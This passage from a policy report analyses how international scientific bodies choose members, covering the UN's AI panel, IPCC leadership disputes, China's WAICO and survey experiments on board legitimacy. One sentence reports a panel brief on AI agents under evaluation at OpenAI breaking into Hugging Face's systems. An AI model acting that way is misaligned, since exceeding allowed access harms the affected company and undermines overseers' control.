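| Basis | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Eastern Europe | Latin America and Caribbean | Western Europe and others | Seats that would move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
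| The panel as appointed | 8 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 15 | – |
| Equal regions | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Number of states | 11 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Population | 8 | 23 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| Square root of each region's population | 9 | 15 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Four seats per region, the rest by population | 8 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| AI publications (estimate) | 1 | 24 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 14 |
| Notable AI models | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 15 |

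The Western group has about 12% of the world's people and 15% of its states, but 37.5% of the panel's seats. Only a formula based on notable AI models would give it more. Africa's share of seats matches its share of the world's population, and is far larger than a formula based on research output would give it. Most of the Western group's extra seats come from Asia-Pacific, which has fewer than it would get under any formula except equal seats for each region. Under the March draft's rule for advisers, the Western group would have had eight members, and Eastern Europe would have had five more than it does now.

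The nationality cap may explain part of this. China and India supply a large share of Asia-Pacific's AI researchers, but together they can fill only four seats. The Western group has a dozen or more medium-sized countries with strong universities, and each can supply a member or two. Asia-Pacific could still have had more seats under the cap, since neither Indonesia, the world's fourth most populous country, nor any Central Asian country has a member on the panel.

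Nationality is also a poor guide to where the members work. Four of the eight Africans work at universities in Europe or North America: Tegawendé Bissyandé in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady in Zurich and Rita Orji in Canada. The members from Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis work at American universities. If members are counted by workplace, the Western group has at least 22 of the 40 and Africa has four.

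Eight members have ties to American universities, including one who has retired and one who is mainly a journalist, but only two of the eight are American. These careers are one reason the panel is strong, because talented researchers tend to go where the computers and salaries are. But they also weaken the panel's claim to know conditions in poorer countries at first hand. Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda, deals every week with shortages that a professor who has moved to Princeton no longer faces.

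Both caps seem to have had an effect. Three countries have the maximum of two nationals. Two members work at Princeton and two are professors at ETH Zurich, so both universities are also at the limit. Nobody outside the UN can tell whether the caps excluded a third candidate from any of these countries or universities.

### Sex, sector and field

The panel has 19 women and 21 men, which is far closer to equality than the biodiversity platform's expert panel. Women hold five of Africa's eight seats and three of Latin America's four, but only three of Asia-Pacific's ten. The shortage of women from one region did not decide the overall balance, which fits the argument for making one body responsible for the complete list. But this may not fully explain the difference between the two panels, because the UN also let people apply without a government's nomination, which may have brought in more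 women.

Sorted by main job, the members divide as follows:

| Sector | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 28 | Balaraman Ravindran, Indian Institute of Technology Madras |
| Companies | 7 | Joëlle Barral, Google DeepMind; Awa Bousso Dramé, CoastGIS |
| Public laboratories and programmes | 3 | Qinghua Lu, CSIRO; Leslie Teo, AI Singapore |
| Journalism and non-profit organisations | 2 | Maria Ressa, Rappler; Bilal Mateen, PATH |

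Some members have ties to both companies and universities. Silvio Savarese, who works at both Salesforce and Stanford, counts here as a company scientist. Tuka Alhanai, Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski count as academics, but each has helped found a company. Critics of the panel's independence later complained mainly that it included employees of large American technology companies.

The members' fields are harder to count because the official biographies are only a sentence or two long. On a rough reading, 14 members work on core methods such as machine learning, language processing and algorithms. Another 13 apply AI to subjects like health, physics and coastal mapping, or build the systems it runs on. Five study how people use computers, and eight work mainly on AI's effects on society, its safety or its governance. Another reader might group half a dozen of them differently.

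The panel has few members from outside science and engineering. Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher, Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights, Neznamov works on AI governance and Ressa is a journalist. The panel has to report on AI's economic effects every year, but only Teo's biography mentions a career in economics. Teo was chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and now leads the development of a language model. The resolution asked for "an interdisciplinary perspective" but set no quota for any discipline. It did set limits for nationality and affiliation, and the Secretary-General met those exactly.

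### The co-chairs and the missing rules

The March draft would have let the Secretary-General appoint the panel's two chairs. The resolution instead lets the members choose them, provided that one co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Ressa of the Philippines. Bengio already chaired the International AI Safety Report, and Ressa had won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021 for defending press freedom.

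The pair balances region, sex and background, and both are famous enough to get heads of government to listen. But choosing Bengio put the same scientist in charge of the two best-known international assessments of AI, which makes it harder to use either as a check on the other.

The members may also elect up to three vice-chairs. The 15 May draft linked the leadership posts to the five regional groups, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). The adopted text calls only for geographical and gender balance. The United Nations' official list of members names no vice-chairs.

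The resolution does not specify how the panel should work, including how members approve a report, what happens when they disagree or who reviews drafts. The IPCC and the biodiversity platform leave such matters to their plenaries. But the UN negotiators had removed the plenary and could not agree on detailed principles to replace it, so, by Oweke's account, they settled for vagueness "out of political expediency". He expects the co-chairs and any vice-chairs to write the rules and then apply them.

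That arrangement keeps governments out, as richer countries wanted. But it leaves 40 people, most of whom had never worked with the UN, to write their own governing rules while also producing a report. They meet mainly online, and members with conflicts of interest can help write the rules on conflicts. The Assembly could have avoided this by adopting a short set of interim rules with the resolution. The IPCC's rules would have been an obvious model for the section on conflicts.

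### The first reports

The panel met in person for the first time in Madrid in April, after Spain offered to host it. On 19 June the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly and heard governments' views, as the resolution requires. In its statement at that session (*EU Statement*, 2026), the European Union congratulated the co-chairs and said it looked forward to the first report.

The report came out on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments and five days before the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the annual UN conference that governments had wanted it for. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven subjects, from the science of AI to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying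 that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The panel worked faster than the IPCC could have, but it had little time to send drafts out for review, which is why the report is called "preliminary".

A week later Tucker and colleagues checked the report for the procedures that the United Kingdom had asked for in February. They found no account of how the panel had weighed evidence, chosen its priorities or settled disagreements. The panel wrote that "no member endorses every point", but did not identify the points in dispute. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel. The critics asked the panel to define consensus and to print minority views alongside the majority's.

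Their request is reasonable, and a research body would need such rules even more. Its board could not use general wording to settle a dispute over a training run, so it would need a voting rule before its first meeting.

The panel has since shown that it can respond to events. On 21 September it published its first thematic brief, a shorter report that the resolution allows at any time. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the brief, which examined how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that summer. The panel issued an unedited advance version to have it ready for the world leaders meeting in New York that week. The allegations about the panel's donors emerged the same month.

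The panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact during its 2027–28 session, so governments that wanted a plenary will have another chance to ask for one.

All 40 members' terms end on the same day, 11 February 2029. The March draft would have staggered the terms, with two years for the first experts and three for the advisers, and would have let members serve a second term. The UN General Assembly's resolution has neither provision, and it has no procedure for replacing a member who resigns. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so if the panel continues, a different Secretary-General will draw up the next list.

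## Why selections end in dispute, and what reduces it

Only two governments voted against the UN's AI panel, but states have fought much harder over other scientific bodies. The best-documented disputes are over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments elect its leaders by secret ballot, with one vote each. In 2002 the United States helped to remove the IPCC's chairman, and in 2023 four candidates competed for the post. The disputes in these elections had several causes, often in combination, and each cause needs a different remedy.

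### Too few seats

A seat brings prestige at home and influence over the body's work. There are always more countries than seats, so giving a seat to one country means denying it to another, however good the candidates are. A government also has little reason to give up after one defeat if it can try for another post the next day.

In July 2023 the IPCC's members met in Nairobi to fill 46 posts: 34 on the bureau, the group of scientists that leads the panel, and 12 on a task force for greenhouse gas inventories. The panel's secretary expected around 30 rounds of voting, but there were more than 45, and 40% more delegates came than at the previous elections in 2015, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–28 July 2023* (2023). Mark Howden of Australia lost four contests before winning a fifth to become a vice-chair of the working group on the impacts of climate change.

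The worst deadlock was over that same working group. South America wanted two vice-chair seats in the group, instead of one there and one in another group, and Europe also wanted a second seat. The secretary proposed adding an unprecedented ninth seat, but the United States objected. Argentina eventually suggested a sequence of votes that settled which regions could compete for each remaining seat. Carlos Méndez of Venezuela, who had lost an earlier vote by 72 to 70, won a seat through this process.

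Adding seats only postpones such disputes. In 2015 the IPCC enlarged its bureau from 31 to 34 members, giving Africa two more seats and Asia one. In 2023, three candidates competed for Africa's two vice-chair positions in each working group.

Founders can expect a dispute when governments ask for more seats before anyone has discussed names, or nominate the same person for one post after another. Making a seat matter less helps. A research body could promise computing time and places in working groups to countries with no national on the board, although this would leave less computing time for the strongest projects. The founders should also fix the number of seats and the order of any votes well in advance. In Nairobi, several countries wanted to reverse the order or decide it by lot, but by then everyone could guess whom a change would help, and the order stayed the same.

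### Different meanings of "representative"

The IPCC's rules cap the number of bureau members from each of six regions. Every region filled its maximum, so the bureau is perfectly balanced regionally by those rules. Excluding the chair, Africa has seven members, Asia six and Europe eight. South America, the Southwest Pacific, and North and Central America with the Caribbean have four each.

Yet women hold only three of the 12 top posts, one fewer than before. Debra Roberts of South Africa would have been the first woman and the first African elected to chair the panel, but she lost the election (Daily Maverick, 2023). Africa has a fifth of the bureau's members, slightly more than its share of the world's people, but governments have never elected an African to lead the panel. People can therefore agree on these figures and still disagree about whether Africa is fairly represented, depending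 on whether they count members or chairs.

The rule on regional balance even worked against Roberts. After the vote for chair, she stood for vice-chair and lost to Ladislaus Chang'a of Tanzania by 111 votes to 42. Other runners-up then competed for another vice-chair post, but Roberts could not, because the three vice-chairs had to come from different regions.

Governments had a similar argument about companies while setting up the UN's new panel on chemicals, waste and pollution, which they founded in Uruguay in June 2025 after more than two years of talks. Some participants wanted scientists from chemical companies to take part directly, because the companies hold data that the panel would need. Andreas Schäffer and colleagues rejected this reasoning in *Environmental Science & Technology* in 2023. They described how companies had cast doubt on inconvenient evidence, and proposed an independent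 auditor to enforce the panel's rules on conflicts of interest. The two sides disagreed about whether a company chemist represents a body of knowledge or her employer, and bargaining over the number of industry seats would not have settled that disagreement.

When two delegations quote different statistics about the same draft list, they probably mean different things by "representative". The remedy is to write a numerical definition before anyone proposes a name. The treaty might require a board of 20 to have at least two members from each region and at least eight women. This makes the negotiations harder, because a group that would have accepted a vague promise learns early that the definition excludes it. But it is better for that group to object to a rule than to 20 named people.

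### Measures of excellence

Hardly any government objects to excellence as a criterion, but governments disagree about how to measure it, because citations, prizes and experience of large projects accumulate in countries that already have money and equipment. A ranking based on merit scores can therefore look neutral while favouring those countries. Board membership adds to their advantage. A member makes contacts, learns early where a field is going and, in a research body, also helps decide who uses the computers, so her country will probably have stronger candidates next time.

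Developing countries have more than 80% of the world's people but contributed little more than 30% of the IPCC's last full assessment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Kenya's environment minister, Soipan Tuya, complained at the opening of the Nairobi meeting that only 11% of authors came from Africa.

Africa has about 19% of the world's population but a much smaller share of its published science, so 11% is low relative to population and probably generous relative to publications. The figure therefore does not prove that the panel chose its authors badly. But anyone who defends the choice on merit will point to publications, which reflect the inequality that Tuya was complaining about.

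Founders should worry when only scientists in a few countries could meet a draft criterion. One example is "has led the training of a frontier model", since a handful of countries produce nearly all such models. Founders can test each criterion by counting how many known researchers in each region would meet it.

The best remedy is to treat excellence as a threshold that every member must meet. The search committee then chooses among the qualified candidates on other grounds, such as field and region. Some famous scientists will lose places to less famous ones and complain publicly. Lowering the threshold for some regions would be worse, because colleagues would treat the members from those regions as second-rate. Jim Skea, the British scientist elected chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 2023, promised more outreach and training for under-represented groups.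 Those measures address the cause, but they take years, and a new board has to be chosen sooner.

### Decisions behind closed doors

In 2002 Rajendra Pachauri replaced the well-regarded Robert Watson as chairman of the IPCC, and the change caused a scandal even though Pachauri was well qualified. Watson, a British-born atmospheric scientist who worked at the World Bank, had held the post since 1996. India nominated Pachauri, an energy economist, and no other government had proposed anyone by the 15 March deadline, according to Lewis (2002).

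In early April the US State Department announced it would support Pachauri. Its statement did not mention Watson, the Mail & Guardian reported. Both men heard the news from the media, according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). European governments and most other industrialised countries eventually renominated Watson. The contest was the first for the post in the panel's history, according to *Oil Giant Bids to Replace Climate Expert* (Brown, 2002).

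The same week, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, published a memo that the oil company ExxonMobil had sent to the White House early in 2001. In it, the company asked whether the United States could have Watson replaced and wrote of his "personal agenda". NRDC claimed in *Confidential Papers Show Exxon Hand in White House Move* (2002) that the administration had complied. On 19 April Pachauri won by 76 votes to 49.

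The memo is good evidence of what ExxonMobil wanted but weaker evidence of why the administration acted, more than a year later. Watson had worked for President Clinton and was a prominent voice for stronger action on climate change, so President Bush's officials had their own reasons to drop him. NRDC's *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* adds that the decision came straight after private talks with oil, electricity and car lobbyists. This timing makes the companies' influence more likely but doesn't prove it. Physics Today stated as fact that the administration had acted on the industry's advice, but did not give its basis for the claim.

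An open explanation might not have satisfied Watson's supporters, but without one they were free to assume the worst. The silence was also unfair to Pachauri, who had not asked for ExxonMobil's help. John Houghton, a senior IPCC scientist who had expected the US government to back Watson, called Pachauri "an able person of high integrity".

The 2023 election was closer, but delegates accepted it more easily.

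| Candidate for chair, 2023 | First round | Run-off |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Skea (United Kingdom) | 64 | 90 |
| Thelma Krug (Brazil) | 50 | 69 |
| Jean-Pascal van Ypersele (Belgium) | 24 | – |
| Debra Roberts (South Africa) | 19 | – |

Skea won 57% of the votes in the run-off, compared with Pachauri's 61% in 2002. Many delegates welcomed his victory enthusiastically, partly because he had a reputation for building consensus and finishing on time. Tellers from Finland and from Saint Kitts and Nevis counted the paper ballots in front of the whole meeting, which calmed any fear of tampering, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

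But this openness took time. Each round lasted at least an hour, the meeting ran into the early hours of Saturday, and many delegates from developing countries had to leave to catch flights. The run-off for chair drew 159 valid votes, but the last contest of the week drew only 81. Spain's candidate won that contest against Türkiye's by 43 to 38, and a Turkish delegate could reasonably have wondered whether the absent countries would have changed the result.

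If a candidate learns about her prospects from a journalist, the process has probably become too closed. Besides publishing the reasons for its slate, a research body could require any government that withdraws support from a sitting member to explain why in writing. This would give the member something to answer, although governments will sometimes give false reasons and no rule can make private lobbying public. The body should hold few votes, early in the meeting, while everyone is still there.

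### Scientists as proxies

Governments often can't tell whether a foreign scientist is independent, so they assume she serves her country's interests. Once one side votes on that assumption, its rivals have to do the same or lose seats.

IPCC delegates gave Physics Today three reasons for the American vote for Pachauri in 2002, none of which concerned his work. They said the vote helped relations with India and let the United States claim to support developing countries. Most important, they said, a panel without an American chairman would have less influence in American politics.

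The Guardian cited diplomats who said that the United States had campaigned behind the scenes for developing countries' votes (quoted in All Our Yesterdays, *April 19, 2002*, 2022). It may well have done so, but those countries also had their own motives. They wanted new leadership, and they rejected a last-minute British proposal for Watson and Pachauri to share the post. None of their own scientists had ever held the chair, so they probably needed little American persuasion to support one.

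The panel did not become quieter under Pachauri. He immediately said that the world had to go far beyond the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that Bush had rejected. In 2007, while he was chairman, the IPCC shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Al Gore, Bush's opponent in the 2000 election. Governments would avoid trouble if they remembered that scientists are unreliable proxies.

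In 2023, candidates from both Russia and Ukraine failed to win a seat on the IPCC's bureau. Russia's Sergey Semenov lost a contest for vice-chair of the IPCC and three rounds of voting for a working group position. Ukraine's Svitlana Krakovska lost to candidates from Latvia, then Venezuela, then Australia. Political alliances unrelated to the candidates sometimes decide these elections, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The ballots are secret, so nobody can say how much the war affected these results. Ukraine's abstention over the Russian member of the UN's AI panel is easier to interpret because its delegate explained it.

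Founders can tell that politics is outweighing scientific merit when delegates ask about a candidate's nationality before her research, or offer their vote in return for a post elsewhere. A secret ballot weakens such deals because a delegate can promise her vote to a bloc and then vote as she likes. Debra Roberts, South Africa's candidate for chair of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 2023, had the African Union's backing but won only 19 votes in the first round, although Africa has 54 states. But secrecy also keeps a parliament from learning how its own government voted.

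A stronger remedy comes from commercial arbitration, where each side receives a list of possible arbitrators and may strike out names without giving reasons. If 30 founding states could each strike one of 200 qualified candidates before the search committee put its slate together, at least 170 would remain, and each state could keep out the person it most feared. But states would first strike outspoken scientists and prominent ones from rival powers, and the board might need them. Founders should offer the right to strike candidates only if a major power would otherwise refuse to join.

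### Objections to the body itself

Some governments criticise a body's members because they dislike what the body does. This tactic is sensible because states that have just voted to create the body won't listen to an attack on its purpose, but even its supporters may worry about a biased member.

If the delegates who spoke to Physics Today were right about Washington's main reason in 2002, the United States wanted to change the chairman to make the panel less influential. In 2026 it was more direct, rejecting the UN AI panel's mandate as well as criticising the selection.

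One sign of such an objection is that the government gets the change it asked for and then finds another complaint. Another is that the government proposes no candidates of its own, but this sign can mislead. In 2002 the United States backed an able alternative to Watson and also nominated Susan Solomon, a scientist at its National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, to co-chair a working group.

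The founders should settle the body's purpose in a separate vote before they discuss members, so that a dispute over a candidate can't reopen it. They should still answer specific complaints, because undecided governments will be listening. But giving extra seats to a government that wants the body to fail would anger everyone else and gain nothing. If the founders refuse those seats, they may have to go ahead without that country's money, computers and data, which is a heavy loss if most of the world's frontier laboratories are there.

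Every UN member can vote on a UN panel's list, even if it doesn't want the panel. A research body has one advantage here, because a state that rejects its purpose can stay out and then has no vote on its board.

### Founding a rival institution

The dispute is most serious when a government that cannot get its way in existing organisations starts a new one. Political scientists call this "competitive regime creation". Guey and colleagues applied the term to the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in June 2026, a month before its founding.

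China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, ten African states and 12 Asian states (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more signed two weeks later, among them Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*). China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*). China was the first country to ratify, and its foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

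The agreement creates only two governing organs, a Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council is made up of states. It elects its own chair, with regard to geographical balance, and decides by consensus if it can. Otherwise a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, with at least two-thirds of all members attending. If all 38 founders ratify, at least 26 would have to attend, and if 26 voted, a decision would need 18 votes.

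The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras warns that two members could then hold a meeting and that a single vote could decide a question. One vote would be enough only if the other member abstained, since otherwise both would have to agree. His wider concern is still reasonable, because an organisation with three members would be a "world" organisation in name only.

Member states will pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. In August the organisation was still settling its leadership and governance, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, but there is no board of scientists,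 so the organisation has not yet faced disputes over how to choose them. It will face those disputes if it creates a scientific board.

Observers disagree about what the organisation is for:

- President Xi Jinping presented it as China's answer to the call of the "Global South", meaning the world's developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres, speaking at the same event, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table".
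- Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that China wants to set the rules for using AI as its models catch up with American ones. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business publication, similarly sees an ambition to lead on standards and infrastructure.
- Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026) describes an attempt to unite developing countries around the Chinese view of AI governance. Ukraine is at war with one of the founding members, so it is not a neutral observer.
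- Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, think that the organisation fills a real gap. No established body they examined combined membership for any state, no test of political values, and an agenda centred on development.

These readings are mostly compatible. China can offer poorer countries something they want and gain influence by doing so, as the United States did with Intelsat. Founding speeches will be a weaker test than whether the Council ever adopts a decision that China opposes and how many senior posts go to people from other countries.

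China proposed the organisation a month before the General Assembly adopted the AI panel's terms of reference, and later accepted a list that included two Chinese members, so the UN's choice of scientists was not the cause. A more likely cause is the Western-led groups that Guey and colleagues describe, which admit only countries with certain shared values. Most developing countries have never had a seat in these groups. A body can therefore face rivals set up by states it left out, as well as by states that lost a vote inside it.

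A split would do more harm to a research body than to an assessment panel. Governments can compare two reports, but two laboratories would divide the money, computers and researchers, and each would have a reason to race the other. The founders should be concerned if states begin to join an alternative during the negotiations.

To keep those states interested, the founders can publish terms on which any country may join later, and let scientists from non-member countries sit on the board, as CERN lets them sit on its Scientific Policy Committee. This weakens security, because board members will see confidential results about powerful models. If the founders deny a rival power that access, they should expect it to build its own laboratory, whatever method they use to choose the board.

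### What procedure can settle

Agreed procedures reduce disputes when those who object want the body to succeed. Governments can agree on the number of seats, a definition of "representative", a threshold for excellence and a duty to give reasons, provided they do so before they know which candidates will benefit. Governments whose candidates lose will still be disappointed, but they will already have accepted the rules.

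Rules can limit the damage from rivalry between states but cannot remove the rivalry. A nationality cap prevents one power from filling the board, and a secret ballot lets small states vote against their patrons' wishes. Neither gives China a reason to trust an American scientist, or the United States a reason to trust a Chinese one. Such trust depends on how the board behaves over several years and on relations between the two governments, which the founders do not control.

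No selection procedure will satisfy a government that does not want the body to exist. The founders can test for this by asking a government that objects which change to the list or the rules would lead it to vote yes. If it names one, they can negotiate that change. If it cannot, they should stop revising the list and find out whether they have enough support without that government.

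## What makes a board trusted: surveys and experiments

Rival governments may need years to decide whether they trust a board, but its founders have to settle its membership and rules before it starts work. Experiments can give the founders some early evidence. Researchers describe an invented committee to many people and randomly vary one detail. If people who read about a half-female committee trust it more than people who read about an all-male one, the gender balance is probably the reason, because the descriptions were otherwise the same.

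### All-male and balanced committees

In a November 2016 experiment reported in *All Male Panels?* (2019), Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo gave a representative sample of Americans a made-up newspaper article about eight state legislators reviewing the penalties for sexual harassment. Depending on the version, the committee consisted of either eight men or four men and four women, and it either raised or lowered the penalties.

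People thought the committee's decision fairer if women had taken part when it lowered the penalties, but women's presence made no difference to their view of the decision when it raised them. In both cases, women's presence improved people's opinion of the process, including whether they trusted the institution and would accept its decision. That improvement was much larger when the committee lowered the penalties, according to a press release on Newswise.

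According to the press release, women's presence raised men's acceptance of the lower penalties twice as much as it raised women's, though the published paper calls the evidence for this difference only suggestive. Clayton suggests that men had less settled views, since 55% of them called sexual harassment a very serious problem, compared with 75% of women.

Clayton and colleagues got the same results in June 2017, so the presidential election of 2016 probably did not cause them. When they used an article about cruelty to farm animals, the number of women on the committee had no effect on what people thought of the decision, but people still preferred the process when the committee was balanced.

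Clayton and colleagues point out that politicians could exploit this by putting women on a committee that is about to take rights away from women. An AI research body could do something similar with nationality, though the experiment did not test that. For example, a programme that gave African universities almost no computing time might look fairer if four Africans sat on the board that approved it.

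A larger experiment gives a better idea of the effect's size. Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo (2025), in *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy*, surveyed more than 17,000 people in 12 democracies in Europe, the Americas and Australasia between 2020 and 2024. Respondents read about an eight-member city council that had decided to require staff training on either sexual harassment or the treatment of farm animals. Some read that half the council members were women. Others read this and also that a new rule had required parties to run equal numbers of men and women.

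The table shows how much higher people rated each balanced council than an all-male one. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers varied.

| Council | Harassment: decision | Harassment: process | Animals: decision | Animals: process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half women, no rule mentioned | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| Half women, elected under the rule | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

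If the ratings follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.85 means the average person who read about the balanced council rated its process higher than about 80% of those who read about the all-male one did. A gain of 0.30 corresponds to about 62%, and no effect would be 50%.

The figures for the process are probably too high, because one of the three questions behind them began by asking people to think about "the gender composition of the council", which told them what the researchers were interested in. In one version of the 2016 study, people saw only photographs of the members and still preferred the balanced committee, so the effect is real even if its size is uncertain. The researchers also left out people who rushed or could not remember what the council had decided, which reduced the sample to 13,274. The results therefore describe attentive people, while most of the public will take little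 notice of a laboratory's board.

The rule requiring equal numbers reduced support for the council somewhat, but much less than having no women would have. In the United States and Britain, however, the rule cancelled the whole benefit of including women for the harassment decision, although people still rated the process higher than an all-male council's. A research body that writes a quota for women into its treaty should expect some criticism in those two countries. It might get less if the treaty sets a minimum for both sexes, as many electoral laws do.

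Neither experiment shows how many women are enough. The 2025 study compared groups with no women to groups that were half women, and the American study found no benefit from a single woman on the committee. The UN's AI panel, with 19 women among 40 members, is close to half. A board with eight women among 20 falls in the untested range, as does the biodiversity platform's panel.

### An international panel of experts

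In *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, Chow and Han (2022) studied a group more like a scientific board than a city council, whose members are elected and all come from the same country. In August 2019 they told 2,557 American adults about an imaginary team of eight experts that the UN's refugee agency had sent to inspect detention centres on the Mexican border. Photographs showed a team that was all white or racially mixed, and all male or half female. The team's report either criticised the United States or found nothing wrong.

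Among those who saw a team of eight white men, 38.9% thought the process fair. The share was 41.9% for men of different races and 41.5% for white men and women, increases too small to count as evidence of an effect. It was 52.4% for a team mixed by both race and gender. Trust was also higher in that team (54.3%) than in the team of white men (42.5%).

Composition again mattered more when people liked the result less. Respondents generally preferred the report that criticised the United States. When the team found nothing wrong, making it fully mixed raised the share who thought the outcome good for Americans from 44.2% to 57.3%. When the team criticised the United States, its membership made no significant difference to opinions of the outcome. A research body's board will often have to announce unwelcome decisions, such as stopping a training run that member states have paid for, and a varied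 membership would probably help most then.

A mixed board would not help with everyone. Among Republicans, the mixed teams did no better than the teams of white men, within the margin of error. Most Democrats (58%) thought the team fair if it criticised the United States, and most Republicans (65%) thought it fair if it did not, but neither party had a majority who thought it fair when it reported the opposite. People with a strong interest in the answer seem to judge experts by the answer they give, and a government whose laboratory the board has just criticised will have a stronger interest than most voters.

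The founders of a global body would most like to know whether nationality has the same effect as race or sex, a question Chow and Han only partly address. In October 2021 they repeated their experiment with 2,901 Americans and, for some of them, labelled each photograph with one of four European or four Latin American countries. The labels barely changed the results, which suggests that people had been responding to race and sex rather than guessing nationalities. But the experiment did not compare a team from eight countries with a team from one, or teams with and without a Chinese expert, and it included no one outside the United States.

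### Procedure and results

Experiments on real international organisations show how much procedures matter to people's confidence in them, compared with results. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) reports a survey experiment with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States in late 2016. It had three rounds: the UN's work on military conflict, the UN's work on climate change, and the International Monetary Fund. In each round, people read one favourable statement about the organisation, for example that it held its meetings in public, and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave all three ratings without reading any statements. The table combines the three rounds.

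| What the statement said about the organisation | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| It helps democracy within countries | Result | 0.528 |
| It makes decisions efficiently | Procedure | 0.460 |
| It makes decisions openly | Procedure | 0.425 |
| It spreads benefits equally | Result | 0.383 |
| It solves problems effectively | Result | 0.368 |
| It gives an equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.256 |

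All six statements raised confidence, but none by much more than half a point. The statement about an equal say, which governments fight over hardest when they divide seats, had the smallest effect. This ranking is rough because Dellmuth and colleagues compared each statement only with the control group, not with the others. Still, the results give no evidence that the public cares more about the seat formula than about whether the body is quick and open.

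The effects also differed between organisations. For the International Monetary Fund, every statement except the one on an equal say raised confidence. For the UN's work on military conflict, only the two statements about democracy and openness did, and for its work on climate change none did. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may set higher standards for organisations with more power over governments, which the Fund has and the climate body lacks. They also suggest that people know less about the Fund, so a single fact changes their opinion more. Either explanation would apply to a new AI laboratory, which would control powerful computers and be almost unknown to the public.

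Every statement in the experiment was positive. Psychologists generally find that bad news affects people more than good news, so news of a hidden conflict of interest could well reduce confidence in a board by more than open meetings had raised it.

Good results do not seem to make up for a bad process. In survey experiments in Germany and Britain about air pollution that crosses borders, people were less willing to put up with poor results when the process was also poor. Telling them to expect good results hardly changed their opinion of the process. A research body may have no discoveries to report for years, and a sound process could make people more patient with it in the meantime.

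### What people already think of scientists

A board of scientists starts with the advantage that people tend to trust scientists. Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell in the range the researchers call low. In most countries, most people also wanted scientists to take a larger part in society and policymaking. *Survey Says Most People Trust Scientists* (Marques, Mede and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, singles out that finding as notable.

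The survey divided trust into four parts, which shows where a board would have most to prove:

| Part of trust | Average (1 to 5) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified to do important research |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists are honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

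Most people already believe that scientists are competent, so adding another prize-winner to the board would probably do little for public trust, though it might improve the board's decisions considerably. People are less sure that scientists listen. Publishing the board's answers to criticism, including criticism it rejects, would address that doubt directly. The survey does not prove that this would work, because it measured opinions without trying to change them.

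Country averages ranged from 3.05 in Albania to 4.30 in Egypt, with Russia at 3.23 and the United States at 3.86. These figures are not a reliable guide to where the board needs most help. Cologna and colleagues found that the questions did not work in quite the same way in every country, so part of a gap between two countries may come from translation or from how readily people pick the top of a scale. All the respondents were online, and some national samples were small, the smallest with 312 people.

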